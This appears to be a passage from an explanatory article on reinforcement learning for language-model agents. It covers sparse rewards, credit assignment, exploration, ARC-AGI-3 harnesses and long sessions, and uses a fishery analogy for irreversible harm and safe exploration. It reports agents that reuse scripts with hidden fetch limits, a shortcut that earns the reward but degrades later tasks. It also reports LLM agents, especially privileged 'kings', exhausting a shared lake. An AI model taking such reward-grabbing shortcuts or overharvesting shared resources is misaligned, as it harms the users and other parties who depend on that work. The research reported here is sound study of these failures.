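A pass-or-fail verdict provides at most one bit of information. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pre-training. If it takes a million tokens, which Ord considers a reasonable guess for the longest tasks of the time, it is about 3 million times less. A million attempts would provide at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes.

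The model gets the full bit only if it succeeds half the time. At a success rate of p, the average information per attempt is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If an agent succeeds 1% of the time, the verdict provides about 0.08 bits of information on average, the same as the result of a chess game that the learner loses 99% of the time. Over 10,000 tokens, that is 0.000008 bits per token.

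An article from the Dwarkesh Podcast adds that the shortage is worst when the model is weak. Suppose a model completing "The sky is" gives "blue" a probability of 1 in 100,000. Pre-training gives it the right word immediately, while reinforcement learning only marks a guess such as "halcyon" as wrong. If each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same computing power, reaching 1 in 100 takes three roughly equal stretches of training, during which each attempt provides 0.08 bits of information or less.

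Ord acknowledges that these figures are upper limits and that a model may not absorb everything pre-training offers. Partial marks could provide more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them. He adds that some information is more valuable than other information. The result of a task is nearly always relevant to that task, unlike the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

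Ord still expects the difference to matter. His best guess is that reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks they practise but adds less general ability than pre-training did. Earlier models surprised their developers with skills nobody had specifically trained, and he expects this to happen less often.

### Why such training works anyway

Pre-training supplies the first successes. In ALFWorld, a common test, an agent reads descriptions of a house and carries out chores such as cooling an object and putting it somewhere. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 4.1% of these tasks before reinforcement learning. If all the tasks were equally hard, about 28% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success. That is enough for GRPO to get started, and training raised the model's success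 rate to 72.8%.

A pretrained model may also need only a little information from its rewards. If it already uses the right method in one attempt out of 100, picking out that method takes about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100). The model doesn't have to learn English, arithmetic or the method itself from the rewards.

The Dwarkesh Podcast article acknowledges that these bits can be unusually valuable. A textbook may explain how to do a task, but it rarely shows how someone noticed and corrected a mistake halfway through. Practice with checkable results can teach this skill directly.

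Developers can also turn a success into a more detailed training target, as AlphaZero's search did. In distillation, a strong model writes out solutions and a smaller model learns to imitate them, so every token again provides a training signal. But the strong model still has to find the solutions first.

Ord used OpenAI's published charts to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more computing power at the time of use would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate relies on a few points from charts with no numbers on one axis. In a separate study, another training algorithm's results improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO's for the same increase in computing power. Epoch AI also notes that scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output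 tokens in April 2025 but only 5 million that December.

Later results are a harder test for Ord's prediction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) attributes the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. The model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath and had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Ord expected such depth in mathematics, where companies concentrate their training. But the model also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, and that score is hard to explain as the result of practice on a narrow range of tasks.

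OpenAI doesn't say how much each kind of training contributed, so the general ability may come mostly from pre-training. A pass-or-fail verdict provides at most one bit of information, but that limit has been a poor guide to how much a pretrained model can achieve.

### Finding the steps that mattered

Even with plenty of successes, GRPO still gives good and bad steps the same score. Zhang counts 56 methods for assigning credit more precisely.

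*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes and extends GiGPO, a method that finds situations that several attempts reached. Suppose four attempts arrive at the same closed fridge. Two open it and later succeed, while two walk away and fail. Ignoring discounting, opening the fridge scores +1 and walking away scores −1. GiGPO adds this local score to the score for the whole attempt. In ALFWorld, GiGPO raised the success rate of the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 86.7%.

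The comparison can mislead when situations look the same but differ. An agent that has already cleaned an apple may see the same closed fridge as one that hasn't, yet be more likely to succeed.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, use hindsight credit, which asks how much more likely an action is among successful attempts than among all attempts. They show that if actions have predictable effects, this ratio is simply

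chance of success after the action / chance of success before it.

GraphHCA uses the logarithm of this ratio as the credit. An action that raises the chance of success from 20% to 60% gets log 3, or about +1.1. If the next action lowers it to 30%, that action gets log 0.5, or about −0.7. A good step can therefore receive positive credit in an attempt that eventually fails.

GraphHCA estimates these chances by merging all attempts at a task into one map of states and working backwards from the successes and failures. Zhu and colleagues report success rates in ALFWorld up to 24.6 percentage points higher than with GRPO and up to 4.7 points higher than with the best other step-level method. Like GiGPO, GraphHCA needs attempts that pass through the same states, and such overlap is less likely on the open web than in a small simulated house.

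A step-level reward model, also called a process reward model, is a second model that scores each step, and it doesn't need repeated states. It can reward the good early steps of a solution that goes wrong later. But someone has to provide examples of good and bad steps, and the model's scores can be wrong. The Dwarkesh Podcast article cites the report on DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, as evidence that such intermediate rewards have been hard to make useful.

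*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent help identify its own important steps. When its history gets too long, the agent writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that provided important evidence. A turn cited in a successful attempt normally gets extra credit. It gets even more if at least two successful attempts cite a similar turn and no failed attempt does, but it gets no extra credit if a failed attempt also cites a similar turn. A turn cited only in failed attempts can get a larger penalty.

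An agent might be asked when Catherine, the saint named after the birthplace of the actor Franco Silva, died. If the agent cites a search for Silva's birthplace in several successful attempts and in no failed ones, that search gets extra credit. Without this comparison, the agent could cite every turn and learn nothing about which ones mattered.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a test whose questions require many searches, the method raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model by 37 points, 8.5 points more than the best competing training method did. The test has only 83 questions, so 8.5 points is about seven questions.

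Du and colleagues avoid much of the credit problem by starting the agent near the end of a recorded success and gradually moving the starting point back, as Go-Explore did. Attempts get longer as the start moves back, so they split each attempt in two. They score the first few steps by how often the agent succeeds from the state those steps lead to, and the remaining steps by comparing different attempts from that state. If three of four attempts succeed after one opening and one of four succeeds after another, the first opening gets more credit. This method requires a recorded success for every training task and a way to restart from the middle.

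The table compares success rates in ALFWorld for two sizes of model.

| Training method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 14.8% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Starting near the goal | 90.1% | 96.1% |
| Whole-attempt credit only, in the *Granularity-Adaptive* study | 85.9% | – |
| Adaptive mix of whole-attempt and step credit, same study | 96.9% | 98.2% |

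The adaptive mix gives more weight to step credit when the agent's response had an unusually low probability under its own model. It scored 11 points higher than whole-attempt credit in the same study. But whole-attempt credit in that study scored 13 points higher than the published figure for GRPO, a similar method, so much of the difference between papers may come from training length and other settings. The best checkpoint for the smaller model was also chosen using results on the evaluation tasks, which makes the 96.9% figure somewhat optimistic.

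ALFWorld tasks last at most 50 steps, so these results don't show how well the methods handle attempts with hundreds of turns. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) found across 1,547 papers on long tasks that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by creating signals for individual steps. They warn that if training and testing rely on the same idea of progress, a mistake in that idea will affect both, and the test won't reveal it.

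Zhang also proves that records of past attempts may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent can press A or B, and a hidden light affects which buttons work. Every recorded attempt succeeded, half with A and half with B. In one world, A always works and B works only when the light is on. In another, B always works and A works only when the light is off. If whoever made the records pressed B when the light was on and A when it was off, both worlds produce identical records, even though A is better on average in the first world and B is better in the second.

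The agent can settle the question by returning to exactly the same state and trying both buttons. For a language-model agent, that means restoring the files, websites and hidden settings as well as the conversation text.

### New strategies or more reliable old ones?

Better credit assignment can only improve attempts the model already makes. Researchers disagree about whether training on outcomes teaches new strategies or mainly makes a model use its existing ones more reliably.

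One way to find out is to give the original model many attempts. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises the rate to 90% makes the model far more useful, but the original model could already solve the problem.

The information argument supports the view that training mostly strengthens existing skills. The Dwarkesh Podcast article argues that a pretrained model that almost never succeeds would get too little information to learn anything. It also suggests why training might make a model less flexible. Suppose a model can solve a problem by a shortcut or by a more general method that it rarely tries. Training reinforces the shortcut because it appears in more successful attempts, and the general method becomes rarer still.

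ROVER's results on mathematics training fit this explanation. Its advantage over the existing methods was larger with 256 attempts than with one, which suggests that those methods had made some correct approaches too rare.

There is also evidence that training can extend what a model can do. Epoch AI writes that more reinforcement learning has enabled models to complete tasks they couldn't complete before, however much computing power they were given when run. Its examples include many of the long software tasks used by the research organisation METR. Self-play also led AlphaGo to the move that experts first thought was a blunder.

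In long tasks, the two views are partly compatible. Suppose a task has ten stages and the model gets through each one 10% of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises each rate to 90%, it will succeed about 35% of the time. The model already had the skill needed for each stage, but no realistic number of attempts would have produced the complete solution before training. A single reward at the end couldn't produce this improvement from the start, because the model would almost never receive it. The model would first need intermediate rewards, starting points near the goal, or practice on shorter tasks.

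### Agents that stop looking around

Training for success can also make an agent explore less. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put language models into three text-based environments with no task and told them to find out as much as possible in up to 100 steps. The researchers had listed the important places, objects and possible actions in advance, and counted how many each model discovered.

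| Model | Share discovered | Share discovered after GRPO on tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | – |

After task training, Qwen2.5-7B stopped exploring after an average of 7 to 12 steps, depending on the environment. Claude Opus 4.5 used most of its 100 steps in two of the three environments, so not all language models stop exploring this early.

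Ye and colleagues then had the same small model carry out tasks using each model's notes. Claude's notes raised the small model's success rate by 8.6 points, while the small model's own notes lowered it by 2.2. A brief, repetitive search can be worse than none because it fills the agent's context with incomplete information.

The researchers also trained models with one exploration attempt for every five task attempts, and rewarded each exploration attempt according to the share of listed items the agent found. This raised Qwen3-4B's average success rate from 73.9% to 77.2%, and to 79.5% when it could explore before each task. In failed attempts, the share of repeated actions fell from 63% to 25%. The method needs a list of items worth discovering, which developers have in a simulated house but often lack elsewhere.

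### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, is a set of games that test whether an agent can work out what to do in an unfamiliar environment. At each step, the agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. It gets no rules, no stated goal and no intermediate rewards (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

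The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with first-time human players. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it.

Models did very badly at first. The best verified score on the semi-private games was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. Within weeks, several groups achieved much higher scores by changing the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory.

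OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* (2026) reports a gain from letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and summarise long histories. In August, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (*Prime Agent*, 2026) used Claude Opus 5 to raise a score from 30% to 95.5%. NVIDIA then reached 100% with the same model in another harness, AVO. GPT-6 Astra improved similarly when it could use OpenAI's own memory features.

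| Model | Basic setup | Improved setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 with Prime Agent | 30% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 with AVO | 30% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Karten and colleagues give the model a running Python session as its only tool. The full history stays on disk, so the model can search it with code even after a summary replaces it in the conversation. The model can also write new instructions and skills for itself, and start copies of itself to work on parts of a problem.

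Zeng and colleagues' harness makes the model write the rules of each game as a program. The model checks the program's predictions against everything it has seen, corrects any errors and then uses the program to plan its moves. The harness scored 99% on the public games, although the researchers used a stronger model to rerun games that had scored below 80 and kept the better result.

None of these harnesses changed the models' weights. During a game, the agents learn mainly from what they see and hardly at all from rewards. A grid of 4,096 squares, each with 16 possible colours, can hold 16,384 bits. Most of the grid stays the same from one step to the next, but the agent still gets far more information from it than from a pass or fail at the end. Ord's limit applies to learning from the final result, so it doesn't restrict learning from what the agents see.

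GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games they solved. It cautions that the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike much of the real world. Smaller systems have improved too. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry in that year's competition, which had to run without internet access, scored 72.56%.

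### Long sessions without a reset

The 27-hour Minecraft run showed that language-model agents can now work for long periods in other simulated environments. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer work, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in simulations, taking about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7%, taking about 75 minutes.

These tests usually start every task from scratch, but a real assistant keeps its files and conversation history from one task to the next. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) therefore gave agents many tasks in a single session. One test, GAIA2, simulates a smartphone with email, a calendar and contacts, and each session had up to 20 tasks. In the other test, each session had up to 40 real programming problems from the same project.

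Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored at most 1.7 points lower on average than when they started each task afresh, while DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 5.9 points lower. The averages don't show the full decline. On the programming problems, GPT-5.4's average fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of problems it solved in all three runs fell by 7.6 points.

One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script saved effort and stayed on disk, so the agent reused it in later tasks without removing the hidden limit. Runs that used scripts with fixed limits succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything. This doesn't prove that the limits caused the failures, because the tasks may have differed in other ways.

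A shortcut like this can earn the full reward for the current task but make later tasks harder. If the environment resets after every task, the agent never encounters the added difficulty, so training can't discourage the shortcut.

In the programming sessions, all three models did worse when agents could keep up to a million tokens of history than when each task started afresh. Scores fell by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek v4 Pro.

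Froger and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter model in long sessions, each with about 100,000 tokens of history from earlier tasks followed by six new tasks. The reward for each task depended on its own result and on the results of later tasks, so a careless script could now lower the agent's reward by causing problems in later tasks.

They trained only on smartphone tasks but also tested the model on programming. After ordinary single-task training, it did 21.9 points worse in long programming sessions than when it started each problem afresh. After training in long sessions, the difference was 6.0 points, and the model spent an average of 2.7 turns per problem testing its work, compared with about 1.1 after single-task training.

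## A fishery: good catches until the stock collapses

A fish stock that has died out cannot be restored, unlike a faulty script left on disk, which an agent can still repair. Suppose a lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each year its owner chooses how much to catch, and the remaining stock then grows by a quarter, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than 20 tonnes remain after fishing, the stock dies out. The reward each year is the catch in tonnes.

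The owner can catch 20 tonnes a year for ever, because the other 80 grow back to 100. Or the owner can take all 100 tonnes at once and get nothing afterwards. With a yearly discount factor of γ, the steady catch is worth

20 + 20γ + 20γ² + ... = 20/(1 − γ).

The steady catch is worth more than 100 only if γ is above 0.8. At 0.9 it is worth 200, and at 0.7 only about 67.

### Why the catch gives no warning

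Each extra tonne caught adds 1 to the year's reward, right up to the last fish. From a full lake, a catch of 80 tonnes leaves just enough fish for the stock to survive, but a catch of 81 destroys it. At a discount factor of 0.9, catching 80 is worth about 173 if the owner then lets the stock recover, while catching 81 is worth 81, so the 81st tonne raises the year's reward by 1 but lowers the value by about 92.

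Milder overfishing takes longer to do its damage. The table follows an owner who catches 25 tonnes a year.

| Year | Stock before fishing | Catch | Stock left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| 2 | 93.8 | 25 | 68.8 |
| 3 | 85.9 | 25 | 60.9 |
| 4 | 76.2 | 25 | 51.2 |
| 5 | 64.0 | 25 | 39.0 |
| 6 | 48.7 | 25 | 23.7 |
| 7 | 29.6 | 25 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward stays the same for seven years and then drops to zero. By then this owner has caught 175 tonnes, while an owner who takes 20 a year has caught 140 and doesn't pull ahead until year 9. The year 7 catch that causes the collapse is no larger than the six before it. If the owner had stopped fishing that year, the lake would have been full again by year 13.

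An owner who measures the stock can see it shrinking, but the measurements don't show how small it can safely get.

### Ignorance and impatience

An agent may destroy the stock because it doesn't know about the threshold, or it may know exactly where the threshold is and still prefer 100 tonnes now. More information helps only in the first case. With a discount factor of 0.7, taking everything is the best policy even for an agent with a perfect model of the lake.

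In *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, Clark (1973) analysed this second case by comparing a wild population with other investments. A discount factor of 0.8 corresponds to an interest rate of 25%, the same rate at which the fish stock in the lake grows. An owner who can earn more than 25% elsewhere does better to sell all the fish and invest the money.

Few investments return 25% a year, but many animal populations grow far more slowly than these fish. If a population of 100 whales grows by 4% a year, its owner can take about 3.8 whales a year forever. At a discount factor of 0.95, those catches are worth 77 whales today, so killing all 100 at once is worth more. For this reason, Clark concluded that wiping out blue whales could be the most profitable policy. The calculation leaves out the cost of catching the last few animals, which may be high enough to save them.

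*A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) shows that if a population needs some minimum size to survive, harvesting it to extinction is optimal when the starting stock is small enough, whatever the discount rate. If the lake started with 19 tonnes, the fish would die out anyway, so even the most patient owner should catch them all.

### The northern cod

The cod off Newfoundland and Labrador once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, declined through the 1970s and recovered briefly in the 1980s. The stock then collapsed, and Canada imposed a moratorium in 1992. The spawning stock (the fish old enough to breed) reached its lowest recorded level in 1995.

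Catch rates were a poor measure of this decline. The fisheries scientists George Rose and David Kulka found in 1999 that the catch per unit of fishing effort had risen as the stock fell, because the remaining cod and the boats had both concentrated in a smaller area. If a stock falls by half and crowds into half the space, a crew that knows where to fish catches as much per hour as before. Official assessments in the 1980s relied partly on commercial catch rates and overestimated the stock.

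The population's growth gave little warning either. The assessment estimates that surplus production, the stock's growth beyond what it needs to replace natural losses, remained positive until the collapse. The fish in the lake also grow back every year until the year they die out.

Fishing and natural deaths both contributed to the collapse. From the 1950s to the 1980s, fishing usually killed more cod than natural causes did, but natural deaths then rose sharply. The estimated natural mortality rate went from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94, which means the share of cod that would survive natural causes for a year fell from at least 67% to about 8%. The sea was unusually cold, and the population of capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991. The safe catch therefore depended on conditions that fishery managers couldn't control or easily predict.

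Unlike the fish in the lake, the cod partly recovered. Canada lifted the moratorium in 2024, after 32 years. At a discount factor of 0.95 per year, a catch 32 years away keeps only 19% of its weight. In 2026 the spawning stock was about 542,000 tonnes, or 2.3 times the limit below which a stock is in the "critical zone". Reported catches in 2025 were 28,245 tonnes, 3.5% of the 1968 peak. Fisheries and Oceans Canada cautions that the stock's official status has improved more than its size, because scientists have also lowered their estimate of the limit. A neighbouring cod stock in the northern Gulf of St. Lawrence has been in the critical zone since 1990 and was at 30% of its limit in 2025, according to a separate update by Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026).

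### Learning to fish in a simulator

Carl Boettiger's group at the University of California, Berkeley, has tested whether reinforcement learning can find better fishing rules. Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues (2023), in *Pretty darn good control*, trained PPO on four simulated fisheries. In the simplest, a stock of size X grows each year by

rX(1 − X/K) − bX²/(c² + X²),

plus some random variation and minus the catch. The first term is ordinary growth, which slows as the stock approaches the capacity K. The second is what predators eat, up to a maximum of b. With the researchers' settings, and without fishing or random variation, a stock above about 0.37 settles at 0.58, while a smaller one sinks to about 0.05. Unlike the lake's threshold, this one comes from the predators, which eat a small stock faster than it can grow.

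The other three fisheries have two competing species and a predator that eats both. The agent earns the weight of its catch for up to 200 simulated years. If any species falls to 0.05 or less, the episode ends and the agent loses 100/t points, where t is the year. With a crash in year 10, the agent therefore loses 10 points and all later catches.

The researchers compared PPO with two standard rules. Under constant mortality, the fishery catches the same fraction of the stock every year. Under constant escapement, it leaves a fixed amount in the water and catches everything above that amount. The patient owner of the lake, who always leaves 80 tonnes, follows the second rule.

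| Simulated fishery | Result |
|---|---|
| One species | PPO matched constant escapement; constant mortality did much worse |
| Three species, one fished | All three did about equally well |
| Three species, two fished | PPO did best, followed by constant mortality |
| The same, with one fished species growing more slowly over time | PPO did best, followed by constant mortality |

In the last fishery, crashes often cut episodes short under the standard rules but rarely under PPO. The species that crashed was usually the predator, which nobody was fishing. PPO had learned to catch less of the predator's prey when the predator became scarce, while the standard rules did not respond to the predator's numbers. Lowering the constant fraction to 80% of its best value also prevented most crashes, but it reduced the catch considerably.

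PPO's policy for the single species also behaved strangely at some very small stock sizes. It fished hard there, although it left other small stocks alone, as constant escapement does. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues think the agent learned this early in training, when the stock was often certain to go extinct and the agent could gain only by catching what was left. Later it almost never let the stock get that low, so it had little chance to unlearn this.

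The researchers also changed the simulation's parameters at random and found that PPO kept its advantage over constant escapement. But they trained a new agent for each version, so the test shows that the method works for many fisheries. It does not show how an agent would perform after training on an inaccurate model of the real fishery. They also assumed that the manager knows the exact size of every population.

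A later study, *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2024), dropped that last assumption. It simulated walleye, a freshwater fish, in lakes in Alberta. About once in 40 years, 10 to 30 times the usual number of young fish survive. The manager sees a survey of the total stock, with a typical error of 10%, and in one version also the average weight of a fish, but nothing else. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated years for two goals.

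| Rule | Total catch | Catch of large fish only |
|---|---|---|
| Constant fraction | 237 | 96 |
| Canada's default precautionary rule | 229 | 91 |
| Precautionary rule with tuned limits | 253 | 89 |
| PPO, seeing total stock | 250 | 93 |
| PPO, seeing total stock and average weight | 249 | 127 |

For total catch, a simple rule with well-chosen limits does as well as a neural network, since the differences are no larger than the normal variation between runs. When only large fish count, PPO with the average weight catches about 30% more than the best alternative. After a year with many young fish, it mostly stops fishing and waits about eight years for them to grow. The agent learned to wait for this delayed reward, but it could practise on millions of simulated years.

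### Language models sharing a lake

These simulations have a single manager. If several people fish the same stock, each has a further reason to take too much. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish. The fish left after each month's catch double, up to 100 tonnes, but the stock collapses if it falls below 5. An agent that leaves one extra tonne in the lake adds two tonnes for the next month, but gets back only 0.4 if the five agents split those equally. Even an agent that doesn't discount the future therefore has reason to take the tonne now, unless its restraint makes the others hold back too.

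The agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then discuss it. If each takes 10 tonnes a month, each ends the year with 120, but if each takes 20 in the first month, the lake is empty. The agents read these rules in their instructions and get no training on the outcomes, so the test is whether they can work out the consequences and cooperate.

Most of the 15 models did badly. Piatti and colleagues also ran equivalent games about a pasture and a polluted river, and many models exhausted the resource in the first month. The best model, GPT-4o, lasted all 12 months in 53% of runs. Discussion reduced overuse by 21%.

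The researchers then warned the agents what would happen if everyone took more than a stated amount, and survival improved greatly. They see this as evidence that the models had failed to think through the long-term effects of their choices. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues got similar results in the fishery in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025). With the warning, GPT-4o-mini lasted all 12 months instead of one. However, the warning also gives the sustainable amount, so part of the benefit may come from the agents no longer having to calculate it.

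GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 lasted the full year without this help. One GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents did no lasting harm, because the others persuaded it to take less after the first month. With three GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake collapsed before the first discussion, and persuasion couldn't help after that because nobody could undo the collapse.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested newer models in a similar game with four agents. In one version, all agents are equal. In another, a "boss" sees what the others have taken before choosing. A "king" also sees this and can take everything that is left. The table gives the share of five runs that lasted all 12 rounds.

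| Model | Equals | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The rewards probably help explain GPT-4o-mini's success among equals. Each agent earns 1 point for every 3 units it takes, but also a quarter of a point for every unit left in the pool. Taking 3 more units therefore gains it only 0.25 points, so the reward partly reflects the harm of overuse. That makes the kings' behaviour more surprising. If 60 units remain, a king who takes them all earns 20 points instead of the 15 it would earn by taking none, and gives up every later round for those 5 extra points.

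Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, used the lake scenario again with five agents and eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent now needed 7 tonnes of fish a round to survive. When fish were plentiful, 52.5% of groups lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving. This rose to 75% when the agents could write laws as short programs and vote on them. The improvement is uncertain because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

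In a harsher version, the lake's capacity shrinks until it can feed only four of the five agents. Laws hardly helped here, as 2.5% of groups with laws avoided starvation, compared with none of those without. Agents often proposed expelling a member but seldom voted for it. Starting with a shared reserve of 100 tonnes raised the figure to 27.5%, as did letting the models reason at length. Acting early also seemed to help. All seven groups that first expelled someone in the first three rounds avoided starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until round seven or later. But Rehm notes that groups able to act early may have been healthier to begin with.

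Many of these models are small or more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would manage a fishery.

### Why trial and error fails

An agent that learns by trial and error finds the lake's threshold by crossing it. An optimistic agent would cross it on purpose, and one that explores at random would take longer to cross it. Suppose an agent manages the lake perfectly, except that in 5% of years it picks a random catch between 0 and 100 tonnes. Even when the lake is full, a fifth of these catches would destroy the stock, so the risk of collapse is at least 1% a year. The stock then has at most a 37% chance of surviving a century.

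Cleverer exploration can't avoid the problem. In a second lake, the fish grow by 16 tonnes a year if the owner keeps the stock at 80, and by 25 tonnes if the owner keeps it at 50. There are two possible versions of this lake. In one, any stock below 80 dies out, while in the other a stock of 50 is safe. The agent can't tell which version it is in until the stock first falls below 80. If it never lets that happen, it loses 9 tonnes a year for ever in the safe version, but if it tries a lower stock, it loses 16 tonnes a year for ever in the other. Whatever the agent does, its total losses keep growing at a constant rate in one of the two versions.

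Guarantees that average losses shrink towards zero therefore assume that the agent can leave any state it enters, or that the environment resets. Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that most algorithms with such guarantees essentially rely on trying all possible behaviours.

A long record without accidents is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a policy causes a disaster once in 10,000 trials on average, there is a 37% chance of seeing none in the first 10,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, one needs n trials without a disaster, where

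(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ = 0.05.

This gives an n of about 30,000. For a fishery with one decision a year, that would take 30,000 years.

### Caution, mentors and limits

An agent doesn't need these trials if it learns about the danger in some other way or gives up some reward to avoid it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, describes an agent that takes the second approach. The agent keeps a set of possible models of the world, each with a probability. It selects the most probable models until their total probability passes a chosen level, then picks the policy whose worst result across those models is best.

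Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the stock dies out if it falls below 20 tonnes, a 30% chance that the threshold is 40 tonnes, and a 10% chance that it is 80. If the chosen level is 85%, the agent considers the first two possibilities and leaves at least 40 tonnes. At 95%, it considers all three and leaves at least 80.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, not cause any kind of event that has never happened before. The designers don't have to list the disasters in advance, but the agent's set of models must include a good enough description of the world, and the ideal version needs far more computing power than any real agent has. The guarantee also covers unprecedented events that would be good, so in the second lake such an agent might catch 16 tonnes a year forever, even if 25 were safe. To address this, Cohen and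 Hutter let the agent hand decisions to a mentor, such as a human expert. They show that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell study how far a mentor can replace dangerous experiments. In their setting, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. They prove that, in general, an agent must either ask the mentor constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor follows a kind of policy that an agent could learn in a setting where catastrophes can't happen, the agent can become nearly as safe as the mentor while the share of rounds in which it asks for help falls towards zero.

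*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to agents that also aim for a high reward. Both the total loss and the number of questions grow more slowly than time, even with infinitely many states. For example, if the number of questions equaled the square root of the number of steps, an agent would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in a million.

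The result depends on the agent applying what it learns in one state to similar states. If a mentor catches 20 tonnes from a stock of 100, the agent can safely catch 20 from a stock of 99. But if the mentor catches 80 and leaves 20, copying it at 99 leaves 19 and destroys the stock. The mentor also has to know what is safe, and in the 1980s the experts who advised on the northern cod were too optimistic.

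A third approach is to forbid dangerous actions. The designer sets a limit, such as "always leave at least 30 tonnes", and the agent maximises its reward within it. This also stops an impatient agent that knows the threshold and would rather take everything now. Canada's default precautionary rule, for example, allows no fishing when the stock is below a set size. Above that size, the fraction of the stock that may be caught rises gradually as the stock grows, until the stock reaches a second, larger size.

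The limit needs a margin for measurement errors. If the true stock is 30 tonnes, a survey that is 10% too high gives 33. With a limit of 20, the agent catches 13 tonnes and leaves 17, which destroys the stock. With a limit of 30, it catches 3 and leaves 27.

Such margins reduce the catch somewhat. In the walleye simulations, Canada's default rule caught about 10% less than the tuned version, which keeps fishing at smaller stock sizes. But the simulated walleye have no threshold below which they die out, so the simulations include the catch lost to extra caution and leave out its main benefit, preventing collapse. Setting a limit also requires estimating the stock size at which the danger begins, and for the northern cod that estimate has changed repeatedly.

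## Sepsis treatment: learning from records when experiments can kill

A fishing agent can practise for millions of simulated years, but no simulator reliably predicts how a critically ill patient will respond to a drug, and doctors can't try dangerous doses to see what happens. Hospitals do have records of how doctors treated thousands of earlier patients and which patients survived. Offline reinforcement learning uses only such records to search for a better treatment policy.

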